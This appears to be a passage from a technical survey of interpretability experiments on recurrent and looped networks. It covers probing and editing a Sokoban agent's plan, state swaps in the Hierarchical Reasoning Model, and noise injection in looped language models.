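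*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent. The version used in most later work has three convolutional layers with memory and applies the stack three times before each move. It receives the current picture of the board at every iteration, so it has input injection. Unlike the maze solvers, it works on a problem that changes as it acts, and it starts each move with the state left from the previous one.

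The network has no built-in search procedure or separate model of the rules. Training adjusted its weights to increase a reward that included points for each box on a target, a bonus for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move, but nothing explicitly for planning. The trained agent solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Guez and colleagues also made medium and hard sets by keeping levels that earlier agents had failed ten times.

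### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of this agent and used probes to look for a plan in its state. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen.

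Each layer's state has 32 numbers at every square, which form a vector g. For each of the five answers k, the probe has a vector of weights w_k, and it picks the answer with the highest score w_k · g. The probe has only 160 weights and uses the state at only one square, so it could hardly solve the puzzle itself.

Bush and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every square with a given label and never applies the label wrongly. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. A probe given the picture of the board instead scored 0 for three of them. The fairer comparison gives both probes a 3×3 patch, since nearby walls provide some clues. With these patches, the probes scored 0.93–0.94 from the state and 0.40–0.42 from the board.

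The plan seems to be a map rather than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a given number of moves ahead. Each probe read the whole state of a layer and had 10,240 weights, but these probes did only slightly better than probes that read the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar map in a separately trained copy of the agent. Their probe predicted box pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

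### What extra iterations do

Bush and colleagues watched the plan form by holding the agent still for five moves, which gave it 15 iterations on an unchanged board. Over those iterations, the decoded plan predicted what the agent later did more accurately. In their examples, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Some early routes are impossible, such as one through a corridor where the agent could not get behind the box to push it. Later iterations replace these with longer routes that work.

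Pauses also help the agent solve levels. Guez and colleagues found that pauses raised the success rate on medium levels by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six pauses, with a slight drop beyond 16.

The benefit depends on how far the plan has to extend. Bush and colleagues built levels where the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that leads to another box. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 pauses to solve at least half the levels.

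Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Six forced pauses removed about three quarters of these early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network extra iterations.

### One edit, step by step

These results show that the plan can be read and that it improves, but the network might not use it to choose its moves. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. In one set of levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

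The simplified example below shows only the fourth box. Each arrow shows which way the agent plans to push the box off that square, and T is the target. The box starts at the leftmost arrow in the third row.

```
usual plan       edit             plan afterwards
. . . . .        . . . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .        . > > > v
. > > > T        . ^ x x T        . ^ . . T
. . . . .        . . . . .        . . . . .
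```

The edit has two parts. At each square marked x, the researchers add the probe's vector for "never" to the state, to discourage the short route. At the box's starting square, they add the vector for "up", the first push of the long route. In both cases the change is

g → g + w_k.

Adding w_k raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, the squared length of w_k. The researchers repeat the "never" part of the edit at every move, but they repeat the arrow part only until the agent pushes the box off its starting square.

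The edit supplies only one arrow of the new route, and the network has to compute the rest. An edit counts as successful only if the agent then solves the whole level by the long route. Bush and colleagues tested 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They did the same for 200 levels in which the agent itself could walk a short or a long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length at the same squares.

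| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely from one set to another. The agent has only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send it down the long one. The box edit in the third layer is therefore the most convincing result, because random vectors almost never worked there. In the first layer, the probe's vectors had a much smaller advantage over random ones.

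Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones spoiled the agent's play, probably by pushing the state outside its normal range. Leaving out the "never" part made the edits less successful, especially for the agent's own route.

Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's play on 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, all of which it failed without pauses. Adding an arrow directing the first box out of the way, or one directing the agent into the corridor, let it solve levels it had failed. Disruption is a less likely explanation here, because the agent still had to complete the level. In the second layer, the agent arrow worked well but the box arrow did no better than random vectors, while in the third layer the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow.

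### Edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits at about 24,000 points on levels from the hard set, where the agent has more than two routes to choose from. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α. If h is the state, p is the probe's vector and the score p · h is below α, the edited state is

h′ = h + ((α − p · h) / ‖p‖²) p.

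Multiplying both sides by p confirms that the new score is α. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

The box moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. At least one of the three alternatives to the planned direction worked in 82.5% of cases. Many of the failures seem to be pushes that would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it later had to leave. The edited arrow therefore influences the next push but does not fully determine it.

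Edits to the agent's own direction worked far less often, at 7.1% on average and 20.7% for the best of the alternatives. Bush and colleagues achieved 90% or more, but they edited the whole short route on levels built around a choice between two paths.

### What happens when the editing stops

Repeating an edit at every move prevents the network from undoing it. In the averaging network from earlier sections, z → (z + x)/2 with x = 8, adding 1 to a finished state once causes an error that soon fades, but adding 1 after every iteration keeps the state near 10. The success rates of Bush and colleagues therefore show that the network uses the edited features, but they don't show that a single edit would last.

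When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing partway through a level, the agent usually replaced a poor imposed plan with a better one and followed it. On one nearly empty level, they directed the first four moves along a roundabout route. At the fifth move, without the edits, the agent switched to a shorter one.

The box had already moved, so the network planned again from the new position rather than returning exactly to its original plan. A researcher could test whether the original arrows come back by editing the plan once while holding the agent still, then decoding it after each iteration. When two routes were equally good, a single edit on the first move was enough to make the agent take the chosen route and keep to it.

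Changing the board tests the same ability without editing the state. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first move, and the network found another way in all five examples they show. In five other examples, they removed walls to open a shorter route. The plan changed in three, and the agent kept its longer route in two. Ten chosen examples cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that the network replaces an impossible plan more reliably than it improves one that is longer than necessary.

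### How the network extends and corrects a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights to find out how this works and found that the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, a grid of values covering the whole board. In some channels, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box at that square in a particular direction, such as right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels, which represent planned movements of the boxes or the agent.

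The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. The picture of the board raises values next to boxes and targets, which starts a route at each end.
2. The convolutional weights copy a high value to the next square along the route, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly when they cannot continue.
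3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. The same weights carry these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the third step on a level where a route extended backward from the target, turned and ran into a wall. Normally the negative value at the wall would erase that branch. When they made the value positive, the network kept the branch and planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Reversing the sign prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for moves coming up soon.

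This is more direct evidence of correction than any recovery time, because it identifies the signal that removes a bad plan and shows what happens without it. The correction removes impossible routes but does not choose the best of the possible ones. In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network kept the shorter one. The network usually finds short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares lengths.

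In 2024 the group found no sign that the network generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The later work shows that the network does represent competing routes at the same time, but the strength of their signals determines which one it chooses. Four more agents, trained separately, had similar channels and similar weights for extending routes.

### What an edit shows that a swap cannot

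Unlike a swap of the whole state, an edit changes only a small part of it and is meant to cause a specific new action. If the agent takes that action, and control edits of the same size do not make it do so, the edited features help determine what the agent does.

Removing features selectively gives similar evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues stopped groups of channels from carrying information over from earlier computation, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Doing it to the 37 other channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The maze solvers could rebuild their state after a single zeroing, but here the information is lost repeatedly throughout the level, so the agent never benefits from a stored plan.

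The conclusions from a probe-based edit depend on the probe. Training selects a vector that predicts the plan, and that vector may include features that only correlate with the plan. Adding the vector changes those features too, and may miss others that matter. Editing the path channels directly avoids part of this problem. For the agent's own moves, direct edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases, against 20.7% with the earlier probe. For box pushes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, too close to distinguish given their margins of error. Edits to channels that hold only the next action succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

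A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some of their edits failed because they changed one square while its neighbours still held the old plan. The network may also keep the same information in several layers. A probe can also read a feature whose removal hardly changes the result, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

Researchers can only edit features they have thought to look for. In the most closely studied Sokoban agent, 21 channels still have no clear meaning. The known mechanism also cannot explain how the agent switches between boxes partway through a plan, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which route it chooses.

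## Swapping states between puzzles in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues returned to the right answer after their whole state was swapped. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver that also receives its puzzle throughout the run, can fail to recover when only half its state is swapped.

### A slow state and a fast state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced HRM as a small network for Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It has about 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 training examples. It keeps two states, each with 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle, and a separate block of layers updates each one. Writing f for the fast state, s for the slow state and x for the puzzle, the two updates are

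fast: f ← F(f, s + x)

slow: s ← S(s, f).

A segment consists of two fast updates and one slow update, done twice. A run lasts up to 16 segments, or 64 fast updates and 32 slow ones. Both states carry over from each segment to the next. The output head reads only the slow state. The puzzle enters at every fast update, but it can reach the slow state only through the fast one.

HRM solves 55.0% of the very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of the 30×30 mazes in its test sets, counting only answers that are right in every cell. Wang and colleagues intended the slow block for abstract planning and the fast block for detailed computation, but this division seems to matter less than repeating the computation. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributes much of the performance to the outer loop of repeated segments. Rodrigues and Kang trained a looped transformer that was the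 same size as HRM but had only one state, and it solved slightly more Sudokus. The two states are still useful for experiments because a researcher can change one and leave the other alone.

### The donor's solution takes over on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang used two released copies of HRM, one trained on Sudoku and one on mazes. They turned off early stopping, so every run lasted 16 segments, which they number as steps 0 to 15. In each swap, they replaced one of the recipient's two states with the donor's state from the same step. They used 250 pairs of puzzles for each task.

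The table shows the changes, in percentage points, in correct cells for Sudoku and in valid paths for mazes. A valid path joins the start to the goal without crossing a wall or branching.

| Change | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Mazes, slow state | Mazes, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor's state at step 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |
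| Zeros at step 15 only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Zeros at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Held fixed from step 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |

The network got 78.3% of Sudoku cells right without a swap, 17.7% after a swap of the slow state at step 4, and 11.6% after a swap at step 15. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about one cell in nine (11.1%), so the final answers had little or nothing to do with the recipient's puzzle. Copying out the clues would have scored at least 21%, since a Sudoku with a unique solution has at least 17 clues in its 81 cells. Rodrigues and Kang found that the answers moved towards the donor's constraints.

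This damage comes from using a state from a different puzzle, not from the interruption. When Rodrigues and Kang moved slow states between steps of the same puzzle, accuracy changed by less than one point. Putting the state from step 9, 12 or 15 into step 2 raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while putting the state from step 10 into steps 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6. They interpret this as evidence that the state steadily improves. On mazes, however, moves in both directions raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, so effects this small are weak evidence.

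The effects are small partly because the network does most of its solving in the early steps. Freezing the slow state from step 1 onward lowered the score by 9.1 points, but freezing it from step 4 onward lowered it by only 2.0. The output head reads only the slow state, so freezing that state amounts to reading the answer early. The test therefore shows when the answer was ready, but not whether later computation depends on it.

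### How long the network had to recover

Rodrigues and Kang write that the donor's state replaces the recipient's "at step k". They do not say outright that they replaced it only once, but that is the natural reading because they describe lasting changes differently, for example as freezing a state "from step k onward". If so, at least 11 full segments followed a swap at step 4, with 44 fast updates and 22 slow ones, all with access to the recipient's puzzle.

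The model seems to have done some computation even after a change at step 15. If the output head had received a slow state of all zeros, it would have produced the same grid for every Sudoku, and a fixed grid is right in about 11% of cells. Accuracy after zeroing at step 15 was 55.8%, so at least one slow update must have come afterwards. The maze swaps also suggest later computation. A donor's path copied straight to the output would hardly ever be valid in the recipient's maze, but about 66% of the answers were valid paths after the slow state was swapped at step 15.

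If the timing was the same for Sudoku swaps, the last segment reached 55.8% accuracy from a blank slow state but did no better than chance from one taken from another puzzle. In that case, a wrong solution was far more harmful than no solution. The maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues showed a much smaller difference, needing about six more iterations after a swap than after zeroing.

### Mazes depend on the other state

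On mazes, the network recovered almost completely from swaps of the slow state, except those at the last step. It did not recover from swaps of the fast state, which lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state holds the path on mazes, while the slow state holds the solution on Sudoku.

Zeroing alone would have made the fast state look unimportant, because erasing it at any one step lowered the score by at most 4.5 points. The network can apparently rebuild a blank fast state from the maze and the slow state, but a fast state containing another maze's path disrupts its answer. The count of valid paths does not show whether the spoiled answers followed the donor maze's route or were simply broken.

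The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Zeroing the slow state at every step lowered the rate of valid paths by 32.5 points but changed the accuracy over all cells by less than one point, because most cells in a maze are walls or open floor that the network only has to copy.

The difference between the tasks may reflect how quickly each network solves its task. On mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% at step 0 to 88.7% after one more segment, then levelled off near 93%. On Sudoku, improvement was more gradual. But the two released networks were trained separately, so the difference could also be due to chance variation in training. Repeating the swaps on several networks per task would test this.

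### Why erasing once can hurt more than erasing every time

Zeroing the slow state only at the last step reduced performance on Sudoku by 26.0 points, more than the 19.3-point drop from zeroing it at every step. The order was the same on mazes, with drops of 38.5 and 32.5 points. This looks paradoxical, because zeroing the state at every step includes zeroing it at the last one.

In both conditions, the puzzle is the same and the slow state is zero at step 15. If the erasure came at the same moment within the segment, the conditions differ only in the fast state. Accuracy was 55.8% when the fast state came from an otherwise normal Sudoku run and 62.5% when it came from a run with repeated erasures.

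Two explanations seem possible, though both are conjecture. Repeatedly erasing the slow state means that partial work can survive from one segment to the next only in the fast state, so more of the solution may build up there. Alternatively, the fast state in a normal run may hold unfinished corrections that make sense only alongside the slow state's draft, so erasing the draft at the last moment would leave them with nothing to correct. Zeroing both states at step 15 would help distinguish between these explanations. If leftover corrections mislead the network, removing them too should raise accuracy above 55.8%.

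A close relative of HRM provides some evidence that the fast state holds unfinished work. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a network that uses one shared block for both kinds of update, then read both states through the output head. The slow state always gave a complete answer, even when it was wrong. The fast state left some cells undecided, and which cells these were changed from one update to the next. On Sudoku, holding the slow state fixed reduced the number of changes in the fast state's answers from about 1,258 per puzzle to 240. On mazes, it increased the number from about 1,346 to 5,277, although one of the three networks accounts for much of that rise. The fast state clearly depends on the slow one, but how it depends on it differs between tasks.

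Freezing either state also reduced the share of solved puzzles to 0% in this network. If the freeze lasted for the whole run, the design guarantees that result, because the answer cannot change while the slow state is frozen and the puzzle cannot enter while the fast state is frozen. Rodrigues and Kang froze the fast state only from step 1 onward, after the puzzle had entered, and found almost no loss of cell accuracy on Sudoku.

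On Sudoku, zeroing the slow state lowered final performance by 6.8 points when done at step 0, 13.0 at step 12 and 26.0 at step 15. A later erasure leaves the network less time to recover, so the loss would grow even if the state were equally important throughout. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the slow state contains more and more of the solution, as Rodrigues and Kang infer. After the erasure at step 0, the network had about 15 segments to recover and still ended 6.8 points short, so its result depends on where it starts.

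### What probes read and what the network uses

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both states. Probes on the Sudoku network's final slow state identified the digit in each cell with 98.9% accuracy. They also predicted whether a cell's digit clashed with another in its row, column or box, with about 88% accuracy for each, and whether it was correct, with 82.5% accuracy.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. About 80% of cells are correct at the end of a run, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would be right about 80% of the time. On mazes, a probe for valid paths reached 95.7%, but about 93% of the final paths are valid, so always predicting "valid" would score nearly as well. The digit probe is much stronger evidence, because a guess among nine digits would rarely be right.

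To test whether the network uses this information, they removed each probe's direction from the state. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the change is

z ← z − (z · w) w.

After the removal, z · w is 0, so that probe can no longer distinguish one case from another. The removals changed the results very little, no more than removing random directions did. A probe can therefore detect a clash between two digits even if the network does not rely on the probe's direction to find or repair it.

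The network may still use information about clashes, because the state may also hold it along other directions, and later updates may restore what the researchers removed. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information had gone. Adding a probe's vector did change the behavior of the Sokoban agents in the previous section, but that tests whether a network responds to a direction. Removing the direction tests whether the network can work without it, which is possible even if the network responds when the direction is added.

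Rodrigues and Kang then tried a richer set of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of features from a dictionary of 2,048, with few active at once. They removed the 50 most active features and compared the effect with removing 50 at random.

| Features removed | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
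| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

The figures are changes in Sudoku cell accuracy, in percentage points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation across the whole state rather than concentrating it in a few features.

Much of the damage may come from passing the state through the autoencoder, which never reproduces it exactly, rather than from removing features. Removing 32 features did over three times as much damage as removing 50, and the random sets followed the same odd pattern. By the paper's count, 704 of the 2,048 features never fire and another 1,095 are active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random 50 drawn from the whole dictionary would include only about six that fire more often. Autoencoder error would explain why removing so little could do as much damage as removing the most active features. Comparing each result with a state passed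 through the autoencoder with no features removed would separate the two effects.

### Wrong answers that hold their place

The swaps suggest that HRM gives its stored solution more weight than its clues. Ren and Liu found something similar without changing the state. They gave HRM Sudokus that were complete except for one row, or even one cell. The network often found the right answer within the first few segments and then overwrote it. It kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles, and sometimes failed throughout a run even when only one cell was empty. The design doesn't force the network to preserve the digits it is given.

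On the hard test puzzles, by contrast, the network's answers stayed correct once it had found them. Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave the network little training in holding a nearly complete grid. They retrained HRM with an added easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. The failures disappeared, and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

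Ren and Liu also took one puzzle with both a right fixed point and a wrong one of the kind described earlier, and started the network from many states around the two. The network reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the right fixed point, but settled at the wrong one when it started closer to that.

To find out what makes a wrong answer attractive, they counted repeated digits:

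E = the sum, over every row, column and box and every digit d, of max(number of d's − 1, 0).

A solved grid has E = 0. Changing one cell gives E = 3, because the new digit appears twice in its row, twice in its column and twice in its box. In the plane that Ren and Liu examined, the wrong fixed point sat in a shallow dip of E. Moving from there to the solution raised the number of conflicts slightly before lowering it to zero. A network whose every step had to reduce conflicts would therefore stay at the wrong fixed point. Ren and Liu stress that this does not establish that HRM minimises E.

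Ren and Liu found that adding noise directly to the state usually made the run unstable, although it occasionally solved a puzzle that the network had failed. Changes outside the state worked better. Renaming the digits to make nine equivalent copies of each puzzle and taking a vote on the answers raised accuracy to 73.2%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites later work in which noise during the run did free HRM from wrong fixed points, so the problem may be how the noise is added.

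Some states that appear to trap a run may only delay it. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran several looped solvers on the same puzzle from many starting states and measured how long each run took to settle. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could make the run take orders of magnitude longer. The slow runs spent a long time near saddle points, which are states that draw a run in from most directions but let it escape along a few. These states decoded to nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end.

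Lai and colleagues also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of equations. Early in training, its wrong solutions were stable fixed points. After about 150,000 training steps, they turned into saddle points, and the network began to solve the equations. So how far training has gone can affect whether a wrong state traps a network permanently or only slows it down.

### How far a local disturbance spreads

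A swap changes the state at every cell at once. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) instead added noise to the state at a single cell and measured where the effects appeared. The paper's score is the share of the total change that stays within a neighbourhood of the disturbed cell. For Sudoku the neighbourhood is the cell's 3×3 box, and for mazes it is the part of the path within one step of the cell.

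After a disturbance to HRM's slow state, about 37% of the resulting change stayed in the neighbourhood of the disturbance on both tasks. An even spread would have left 11.1% there on Sudoku and 2.6% on mazes. The effects of a slow update are therefore concentrated near their source, which is evidence against the idea that the slow state holds only global plans. On mazes, disturbances that the slow state carried from one cycle to the next spread more widely.

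Miyanishi and Morimura measured how far the disturbance spread, but not whether the network later removed it. Their results suggest why correcting a whole grid could be hard. A clue that contradicts the donor's solution may change mainly the cells around it, leaving the donor's digits elsewhere consistent with one another.

### Why the maze networks repair swaps and HRM does not

The two sets of experiments were scored differently, which makes HRM look somewhat worse. Bansal and colleagues reported the highest accuracy at any iteration, whereas Rodrigues and Kang scored the answer after a fixed 16 segments. A network that recovered slowly could pass the first test and fail the second. But HRM had at least 11 segments after a swap at step 4, and an undisturbed run gets about 73% of Sudoku cells correct in a single segment. Lack of time can explain the failure only if the donor's state greatly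 slows the network, as the saddle points described by Lai and colleagues might. Running HRM well beyond 16 segments after a swap would test this.

HRM's design might also be responsible, since the puzzle reaches the slow state only indirectly, but this cannot be the whole explanation. On mazes, a network with the same design recovered from swaps of the slow state but not from swaps of the fast state, which receives the maze at every update.

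A third possibility is that HRM works from a stored copy of the puzzle. On Sudoku, probes on the slow state identified which cells were clues with 99.6% accuracy at the first step and 97.2% at the last. On mazes, probes recovered the walls perfectly from both states. A donor's state would then contain the donor's puzzle as well as its solution, and the network might follow that puzzle instead of the fresh input. A blank state contains no competing puzzle, which would explain why it does much less harm. This is still a conjecture, but cutting off the input after the first segment would test it directly.

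Sudoku's rules may also make a swapped state harder to repair. A donor's finished solution obeys every rule, so E is 0 and the only errors are disagreements with the recipient's clues. Shen and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers of their network, fast updates attended slightly more than slow updates to cells whose digits clashed. A network that looks for clashes within its draft would find none in a donor's solution. In a maze, by contrast, the donor's path runs into the recipient's walls at many points. Researchers could test this idea by swapping in donor grids that contain a few repeated digits. If the network repaired those swaps more often than swaps of perfect solutions, the donor's consistency would be part of what makes repair difficult.

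Rodrigues and Kang swapped one state at a time, which leaves HRM with two states from different puzzles. Training never produces such a mix, so the network may handle it worse than a matching pair from the donor puzzle. Or it could handle the mix better, because the remaining state still holds information about the recipient puzzle. Only swapping both states together would match what Bansal and colleagues did to their maze solvers.

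## Noise in looped language models

The puzzle solvers in the previous sections spend a whole run on one problem, but a looped language model makes a separate run for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Its state has one vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text so far, and a mechanism called attention lets each vector draw on those of earlier tokens. After the last iteration, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and starts another run. The "current solution" in a single run is therefore only the model's best guess at the next token.

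### A prompt that enters once, or at every iteration

Ouro and LoopUS are prompt-once models, in which the embedded prompt is the starting state and the block never receives it again. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo are rereading models, which use input injection. Layers outside the loop turn the prompt into fixed vectors, and the block receives these vectors at every iteration. The state starts as random numbers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They took input injection from the maze solvers of Bansal and colleagues, and the random start from the work of Anil and colleagues on path independence. They compare the design to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps until it fits some data, and needs the data at every step.

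A model trained to reread its input depends on it heavily. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a test that gave the block the model's own changing state instead of the fixed copy of the input. The average prediction error rose from 2.68 to 3.38 on a logarithmic scale, so the model gave the right next token about half as much probability as before.

### Noise before the first iteration

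In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues added noise to eight models from four families. They scaled the noise to the size of the starting state u:

ũ = u + α‖u‖ · η/‖η‖.

Here η is a vector of random numbers, and α is the length of the noise relative to that of the state. They used 100 prompts from each of several sets, and for each prompt generated one answer without noise and three at each noise level. The models always chose the most likely token, so the noise was the only source of randomness in the answers.

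For a prompt-once model, the starting state is the prompt. In a space with about 2,000 dimensions, random noise is almost exactly at right angles to any given vector, so the cosine between the noisy state and the original is about

1/√(1 + α²).

This value is 0.71 when the noise is as large as the state, 0.45 when it is twice as large and 0.24 when it is four times as large. When asked which Virginia town the CIA is in, Ouro-1.4B still answered Langley with noise as large as the state. With noise twice as large, it named Langley but added "not in Massachusetts", and with noise four times as large, it wrote broken text.

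The table shows the share of answers that were fluent and on topic for six of the models. The other two, versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, also collapsed.

| Model | Receives the prompt | No noise | Noise 4× the state | Noise 50× the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Once | 75% | 1% | Not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | Once | 79% | 0% | Not tested |
| LoopUS | Once | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Parcae | Every iteration | 35% | 34% | 29% |
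| Huginn | Every iteration | 63% | 54% | 63% |
| Rec-OLMo | Every iteration | 44% | 45% | 44% |

When the noise was four times the size of the state, 46% to 89% of the prompt-once models' answers were broken, for example by repetition. Most of the others were fluent text on unrelated subjects, such as mathematics or Python code. Olszowiec and colleagues call this prompt amnesia, because the noise removes the question but leaves the ability to write. The rereading models kept roughly their usual rates of broken and on-topic answers at every noise level. Parcae and Rec-OLMo score low even without noise because they are base models, not trained to follow instructions, and often repeat a request instead of answering it. These rates come from safety-testing prompts, but the two designs differed in the same way on factual questions.

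The paper's main text puts the noise at the last prompt position only, but the formula in the appendix puts it at every prompt position. Prompt amnesia is easier to explain if the noise covered the whole prompt, because with noise at only the last position, later tokens could still have attended to the rest of the question.

### Why this is weaker evidence than the maze result

The split matches the maze solvers, where only networks with input injection recovered from noise. The reason is the same, because only a model that rereads its input still has an intact copy of the problem. But the maze experiment added noise after the first iteration, to networks that had never trained from random states. In the language models, the noise came before any computation, so there was no partial solution to damage.

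Noise added at the start barely damages a rereading model's state, because that state is already random. The result is another random state, only longer, and these models were trained to reach an answer from random states. Noise at 50 times the state's size makes the starting state about 50 times longer than any in training, but Huginn rescales its state at the end of every iteration, so the extra length does not last.

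The answers fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, Huginn's noisy answers had a similarity of 0.65 to its clean ones when the noise was four times the state's size, and 0.63 when it was 50 times. Any change of starting state probably leads to slightly different wording, because if the noise itself were causing the differences, more noise should have caused bigger ones. Olszowiec and colleagues used one fixed random start for all their clean runs. Comparing those answers with answers from clean runs with other random starts would show whether the noise had any effect of its own.

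The scoring also does not measure whether the answers stayed correct. An answer counted as on topic if its opening contained at least 15% of the main words in the request, so a wrong answer could easily pass. Huginn's similarity was higher on factual questions, at just over 0.8, and wording and correctness are more closely tied there.

The comparison also does not isolate input injection, because all three rereading models were trained from random starting states and with a varying number of iterations, while none of the prompt-once models started from random states. Theory explains why a prompt-once model cannot recover a prompt that noise has erased, but the experiment does not show how well a rereading model would perform under noise without training from random starts.

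### Small disturbances grow through the text

Even noise too weak to harm a prompt-once model's answer can change its wording. With noise a quarter of the state's size, the Ouro models still ranked the same first token highest for 92–98% of prompts. After 40 tokens, however, the noisy and clean runs agreed on only 58–72% of tokens, and after 100 on 26–48%. Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from different text. The difference is then part of the input, so looping on later tokens cannot remove it.

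This complicates the study's comparison of states in noisy and clean runs. Olszowiec and colleagues report that rereading loops shrink the difference between these states. By the last iteration, it was 0.93–0.97 of its size after the first iteration in Huginn and 0.71–0.91 in Rec-OLMo. In LoopUS it grew nine- or tenfold. These ratios are averages over the answer's tokens, where no noise was added. They are a poor measure of how fast the original noise fades, because the two runs can produce different texts, and different texts should produce different states however well the loop corrects errors. Measuring only the first token's run, before the texts can diverge, would avoid the problem.

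### When the state settles and when the token is decided

The study also measured how often states settled in undisturbed runs, counting a state as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. In the rereading models, 98–100% of tokens settled, compared with 100% in LoopUS, 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

Settling did not protect LoopUS from noise. A prompt-once loop can settle perfectly well on a state that follows from a damaged prompt.

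The predicted token usually became final well before the state settled. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76–89% of answer tokens were final after the first iteration, and most later changes in the predictions only increased the model's confidence. In LoopUS, 33% of tokens were final after the first iteration and 96% after the second. Only Huginn was gradual, with 33% of tokens final after the first iteration and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

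So a current guess can be read from the state throughout, and in most models it seldom changes. For Ouro, this is partly because training rewarded a correct prediction after every iteration. The final token can also be wrong. To measure accuracy, Olszowiec and colleagues had each model predict the next token of the prompt. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62% over 16 iterations. Ouro-1.4B showed mild overthinking, with accuracy peaking at 60.5% around the third or fourth iteration, close to the four used in training, and falling to 58.0% by the sixth.

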